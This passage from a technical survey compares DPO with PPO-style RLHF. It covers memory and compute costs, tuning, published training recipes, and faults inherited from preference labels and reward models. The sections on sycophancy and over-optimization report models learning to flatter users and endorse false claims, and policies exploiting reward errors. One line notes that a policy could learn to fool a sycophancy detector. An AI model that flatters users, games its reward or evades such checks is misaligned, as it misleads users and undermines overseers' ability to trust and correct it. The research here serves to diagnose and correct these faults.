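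The same paper lists scores for two other agents before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added about 10 points on average to the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 over four benchmarks, whereas DPO added 2.7 to OffSeeker on the same four. For the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive, reinforcement learning added only about one point over three benchmarks. These agents differ in size, data and starting model, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that offline training can produce a good agent, but not how much online training would have added to it.

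### Memory, time and tuning

Part of the case for DPO has always been that it needs fewer computing resources than RLHF, and the difference is large. The table includes only the memory taken up by the weights of the networks each method uses, assuming 13 billion parameters per network and two bytes per parameter.

| Method | Networks in memory | Weights | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
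| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value model | 104 GB | Yes |
| GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model | 78 GB | Yes |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference, reward model or AI judge | 78 GB | Yes |
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference | 52 GB | No |
| Offline DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | 26 GB | No |

The setup in the last row is possible because the answers in the dataset never change. A developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, save its log-probabilities and then unload it, which Lambert says halves peak memory. Online DPO can't do this because its answers are generated during training. Training also needs memory for gradients and the optimizer's records, for both the policy and the value model in PPO but only for the policy in DPO.

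Generating answers takes even more of the budget than storing the networks. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, it accounted for over 95 percent of the training time. PPO on UltraFeedback took three days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. DPO took nine hours on the same data, less than the ten hours needed just to fit PPO's reward model. (The paper gives no chip count for the DPO run, so the exact ratio is uncertain.)

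The researchers sped up PPO by having the model write answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. This cut training from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so the faster version lost almost all of PPO's advantage.

Online training costs even more when each answer involves paid services. Zhou and colleagues tried GRPO on a research agent and spent about $350 on web searches in 50 training steps, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that DeepDive's developers spent more than $4,300. For their own method, they list a search cost of zero, but this excludes the web searches their agent made to produce the attempts it learned from. Other researchers can now reuse those records for free.

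The amount of tuning each method needs is harder to compare. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as needing almost no tuning. Ivison and colleagues ended up using published settings from earlier DPO projects. For PPO, they had to adjust the KL penalty for different reward models, and training for more than one pass sometimes made the model collapse completely.

DPO is not free of this problem either. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues ran standard offline DPO on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model with 60 combinations of learning rate, beta and batch size. The ten best finished within half a point of each other, and the top one raised the average score by 4.1 points. A variant that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length raised the average by 5.5 points, but half of the first 16 settings they tried for it brought no gain. Changing the DPO loss made a bigger difference here than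 switching from DPO to PPO did in the 13-billion-parameter comparison.

Settings also fail to carry over between model sizes. When the Apertus team applied the 8-billion-parameter model's online DPO settings to an older 70-billion-parameter model, the larger model's coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and its answers shrank from 280 tokens to 160. Lowering the learning rate and raising beta fixed this. Such experiments are much easier to repeat with offline DPO, which ran on 16 computing nodes for the final 70-billion-parameter model, while online DPO ran on 144.

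### How developers combine the methods

Published training recipes usually combine DPO with reinforcement learning. They usually apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, and DPO to qualities that no program can check.

Developers who use both DPO and reinforcement learning don't always run them in the same order. The Allen Institute for AI ran DPO first for Olmo 3, then reinforcement learning. The Apertus team ran reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before DPO. The team didn't fit a reward model to comparisons for either size of Apertus, so neither size went through two-stage RLHF.

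In Apertus, the preference stage raised the average score on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3 to 54.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3 to 61.2 percent for the larger one. The larger model's largest gain was 25.9 points, in chat. The 8-billion-parameter model then had a short final stage in which it learned from written feedback on how well its answers followed the project's charter.

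The team chose its DPO versions by experiment, and the results don't simply favor online training. On an intermediate 8-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues compared four options:

| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |
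| Both kinds of pairs in every step | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Combining the two worked best here, but online DPO did as well as the combination on the final 8-billion-parameter models, so the team kept the simpler method.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, offline DPO alone slightly outscored online DPO, by 56.1 to 55.5. Its lead came almost entirely from chat, where it scored 39.5 to online DPO's 24.2. Online DPO did better at following instructions and on tests of knowledge. Offline DPO also raised the average length of the model's answers from 253 to 501 tokens. The chat tests were scored by language models, which tend to give longer answers higher scores, so part of the chat gain may reflect length. The final recipe used both methods in sequence.

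Some evidence supports using both kinds of training signal. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that training only on checkable tasks did little to improve performance on other tasks and sometimes made it worse. Training only on the other tasks had the same effect on checkable ones. Models trained on one kind and then the other improved on both.

Other developers put a reward model back into DPO. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO as an extra alignment step for a model that handles images and text. A reward model estimates the probability that each answer in a pair would win. The loss uses those probabilities instead of a hard label that marks one answer as the winner, much as DP3O does with fixed pairs.

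Purely offline DPO remains common where simplicity matters most. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment, though its source is a 2024 paper. Lambert lists Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a variant of it, and he recommends that most practitioners start with such methods and AI-labelled pairs. He says their results are "a hair behind" those of reinforcement learning, but he thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. He expects the gap to last because developers who build reinforcement-learning systems for reasoning models can reuse them for preference training.

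All of these recipes come from developers who publish them. Xu and colleagues point out that the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest openly released models usually come without their data, code or training recipes. In 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* described ChatGPT and Claude as trained with PPO, but that is weak evidence about how their successors are trained. The leading companies have not made public how widely they use DPO today.

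## Which faults come from the comparisons and which from the method

Models trained on human preferences tend to flatter users, write too much and drift toward answers that score well without being good. Some of these faults come from the people who label the comparisons, so any method that fits the same labels will have them too. Others come from optimizing a policy against an imperfect reward model, which offline DPO doesn't use.

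| Fault | Where it starts | What offline DPO does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers favor agreement or length | Comparisons | Keeps it |
| Labelers disagree, or their preferences form a circle | Comparisons, and the use of a single score per answer | Keeps it, and makes one remedy harder |
| Labelers can't judge the answers | Comparisons | Keeps it |
| The policy exploits errors in the reward | Reward model and optimization | Changes its form |

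### How a bias enters both losses

Suppose labelers respond to the true reward $r^*$ but also like some feature of an answer, such as agreement with the user. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if not, and let $\theta$ measure how much labelers favor it. They then choose according to a perceived reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + \theta\,\delta(y)$$

An explicit reward model learns $\tilde r$ because it is fit only to the labelers' choices. DPO's implicit reward is fit to the same choices, so it learns $\tilde r$ too. With either method, if two answers are equally good and only one has the feature, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by $e^{\theta/\beta}$. If labelers pick the answer with the feature 60 percent of the time when quality is equal, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds grow 58-fold.

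Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this in *BA-DPO* by deliberately introducing a bias. They signed each answer in UltraFeedback with a first name that suggests a gender and a race, then simulated 60 annotators who, when two answers were equally good, chose the one with a favored name about 73 percent of the time on average. Before DPO, the policy used favored and other names equally often. Afterward, it used favored names 96 percent of the time.

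BA-DPO adds an adjustable bias for each annotator to the DPO loss, which removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift. But the BA-DPO paper also proves that votes reveal only how biased annotators are relative to one another. If everyone favors long answers, the votes look the same as they would if long answers were better. The developer has to decide how common the feature should be, and by default BA-DPO keeps it as common as it was in the reference model. The proof holds for any reward function, so fitting a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

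### Length

In the HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) found that DPO amplified this small difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the dataset. The same happened with Reddit summaries, and a smaller beta made the answers even longer.

PPO has the same fault of lengthening answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and length accounted for 98 percent of the gain in reward. When they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, the policy beat the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent with the learned reward. Language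 models picked the winners, and they may also favor long answers.

Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward model, which picks up the length bias in the labels too easily. When they balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. Park and colleagues' result shows that the bias can grow without a separate reward model, since DPO doesn't use one.

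Both methods also allow a correction. Park and colleagues charge the policy $\alpha$ for each token, which changes the DPO loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length. If the preferred answer is the longer one, its length already explains part of the choice, so the policy changes less. Among models that wrote answers of similar length, the correction raised win rates by up to about 20 percent on HH-RLHF. Correcting PPO was harder. In several of Singhal and colleagues' runs, penalizing long answers or leaving them out stopped the reward from rising at all.

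### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each pair of answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF using 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Across 1,404 requests for personal advice in *ELEPHANT* (2025), the preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

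Agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how agreeable each answer was. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
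|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, but Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored agreement with users who were wrong about moral or personal matters. The annotators for Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to capture diverse values, slightly favored the less agreeable answer, so the size of the bias depends on whom developers ask and how.

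In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a bias changes behavior. Under light optimization, a policy becomes more sycophantic if answers that agree with a user's false claim earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. The size of the change also depends on the starting policy. If that policy agrees with a false claim 20 percent of the time, and agreement earns 0.1 of extra reward with beta at 0.1, the share rises to 40 percent. With the same reward and beta, a policy that starts at 0.1 percent would stay below 0.3 percent.

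They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, so the same labels can have opposite effects on different prompts.

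DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the theory applies to it too. But measurements on DPO-trained models suggest that preference training is often not the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on every training stage of three open models, two trained with DPO and one with a close relative. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In Tülu 3, DPO raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8 to 92.0 percent but made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

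Two findings seem to conflict. Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3's rate of giving in from 12 to 32 percent, while Yang and colleagues, on a similar test, measured a rise from only 60.5 to 63.8 percent. Yang's simulated users argued harder, moving from simple objections to made-up justifications and citations, so the fine-tuned model already gave in much more often before DPO. The two studies agree about Tülu 3, whose official DPO stage slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu's pairs with ones made by the size rule, the rate more than doubled, so the choice of pairs mattered more than the use of DPO.

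Reading the Olmo 3 pairs would not have revealed that they could teach a policy sycophancy. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. The policy learned sycophancy from slight differences spread across the whole dataset. Six other losses that train on pairs produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. All seven losses train the policy directly, so it remains unknown whether using a separate reward model would have led to the same result.

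### When labelers disagree

Standard RLHF and DPO fit one reward to everybody's choices. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show what can go wrong with three equally common kinds of reader:

| Summary | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

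Medium summaries have the lowest average reward. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a randomly chosen reader prefers medium to each of the other lengths 50.3 percent of the time, because a reader who loves long summaries still makes only one choice per comparison. With beta at 0.1 and a reference model that produces each length equally often, the policy with the best average reward would write medium summaries 2 percent of the time. Policies trained with RLHF or DPO would write them 36 percent of the time, more often than either other length.

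Both methods rank answers by their Borda count, which is how often an answer beats the other answers in the data. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives developers included, even with unlimited labels. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this by estimating rewards for each political group from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The third of the four options had the highest Borda count, although the fourth had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each option appeared in comparisons produced a different Borda winner.

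Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad this can get. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction that training delivers, in the worst case. If users could have averaged 0.8 and end up with 0.2, the distortion is 4. Let each user's satisfaction lie between 0 and 1, and let $s$ measure how sharply choices respond to differences in it:

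$$P(\text{user prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(s\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$$

With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $s/2$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in most comparisons, achieves this limit. In this analysis, RLHF and DPO have the same distortion, which is at least about $s$ when the policy is unconstrained and can grow exponentially with $s$ when the policy has to stay near a reference model. These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much satisfaction a typical chatbot loses.

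Skipping the reward model also has a specific disadvantage when users disagree. No method can recover the average reward across users from anonymous labels. But if developers know which kind of user gave each label, they can fit a reward model for each kind, average the scores and optimize the policy against that average. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that reaches the same policy directly, without a reward model, when every kind of user labels every pair. However, it uses only the pairs on which all of them agree. They prove that no direct loss can use the remaining pairs and still guarantee the right policy.

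### Preferences that run in a circle

In the earlier example, a perfectly balanced circle of preferences left both methods at the reference model. An unbalanced circle can do more harm. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. If developers compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 0.42, B −0.42 and C zero. This fit predicts that 60 percent of people prefer A to C, but only 40 percent do. With beta at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, RLHF and DPO both produce A 98 percent of the time.

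Nash learning with no limit on how far the policy can move would answer C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. No other policy would win more than half of its comparisons against this mixture. Both RLHF and DPO would need a different objective to find it. The distortion theorems don't show how often real labelers produce circular preferences, so the practical importance of this fault is uncertain.

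### Answers that people can't judge

A labeler who compares two long proofs or two explanations of a rare disease may not know which is right. If the labeler guesses at random, both methods learn a weaker preference. Suppose 90 percent of competent judges would choose the correct answer, but labelers guess 40 percent of the time. The recorded preference is then 74 percent, which roughly halves the fitted gap between the scores. In both methods, this has roughly the same effect as doubling beta.

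Random errors also make reward models less reliable when labels are limited. Zhang and colleagues' noise experiment showed that repeated training on a faulty reward model can make the damage worse.

Labelers who can't check an answer may also rely on signs of quality, such as jargon that makes it sound expert, and the resulting error doesn't average out. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. In loss terms, this bias is another $\theta$, and DPO would amplify it as RLHF does. Held-out labels from the same people share the error, so a reward model can score well on them and still be wrong. Shapira and colleagues also point out that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that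 repeats it.

### Over-optimization with and without a reward model

A reward model can make errors even when its labels are good. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the expense of repeatedly asking people, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained a second, imperfect reward model on its choices. They then optimized policies against the second model and scored the results with the gold model. Past a certain point, more optimization lowered the gold score.

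For reinforcement learning, the gold score relative to the starting policy follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. By the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, the whole gain has disappeared.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and a third direct loss, using seven values of beta. As policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models were at their best after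 a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO and larger models were less affected. Adding Park and colleagues' length correction did not prevent the decline, so the policies were exploiting more than length.

Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the similar shape is weak evidence of a shared cause. In addition, GPT-4 judged the summaries, and its preferences are not a true gold reward.

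The mechanism is probably different. Offline DPO never searches for answers that a reward model overrates, but its loss doesn't determine the probability of answers that weren't compared, as the earlier example with answer C showed. This holds even when labelers disagree about A and B. In Rafailov and colleagues' small simulations, DPO and the two other losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Mistakes in DPO's implicit reward therefore directly affect the policy.

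### What a separate reward model offers to oversight

Developers can test a reward model before they train the policy, when its mistakes are easier to fix. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four public reward models. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, vagueness or flattery, and asked people to compare the versions. On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4 percent of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across all five features, the exaggerated feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

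The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one. This required no new policy and reduced disagreement modestly, to 32.5 percent. Performance on RewardBench, a standard set of held-out comparisons, stayed about the same.

Such checks are useful because, in Shapira and colleagues' test, the reward gap predicted which prompts would lead to more sycophancy after optimization. They derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. With the right penalty, the correction makes the smallest change to the final policy that keeps sycophancy from rising. They have not tested it in training, and it needs a reliable detector of such agreement, which a policy could learn to fool.

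Developers can also reuse a reward model to choose among several answers at run time, to label fresh pairs or to train another policy.

Supporters of DPO can reply that its implicit reward can be used in all the same ways. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes using it to label new pairs. The answers it ranked first were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it ranked last. With a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter. Developers had thus found a bias in an implicit reward, corrected it and kept using the reward. Park and colleagues' length term and Ferrara and colleagues' annotator terms make corrections during DPO training itself.

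But DPO produces an implicit reward and its policy together, so a developer who finds a fault in the reward has already trained the faulty policy. The developer then has to train again, although offline DPO makes this take fairly little compute. Testing the implicit reward on held-out comparisons may also tell the developer little about the policy's answers. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the test results and the quality of the answers among DPO models of the same size. Tang and colleagues' results on ranking and writing suggest the same.

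The implicit reward also can't serve as an independent check, because it is calculated from the policy's own probabilities. If the policy drifts toward bad answers, their implicit rewards rise too. An explicit reward model can still score those answers low. Developers who prefer DPO can train one as an additional network on the same comparisons and use it only for auditing. It would reproduce the labelers' biases, so they would also need tests with known answers, like Shapira and colleagues' factual questions.
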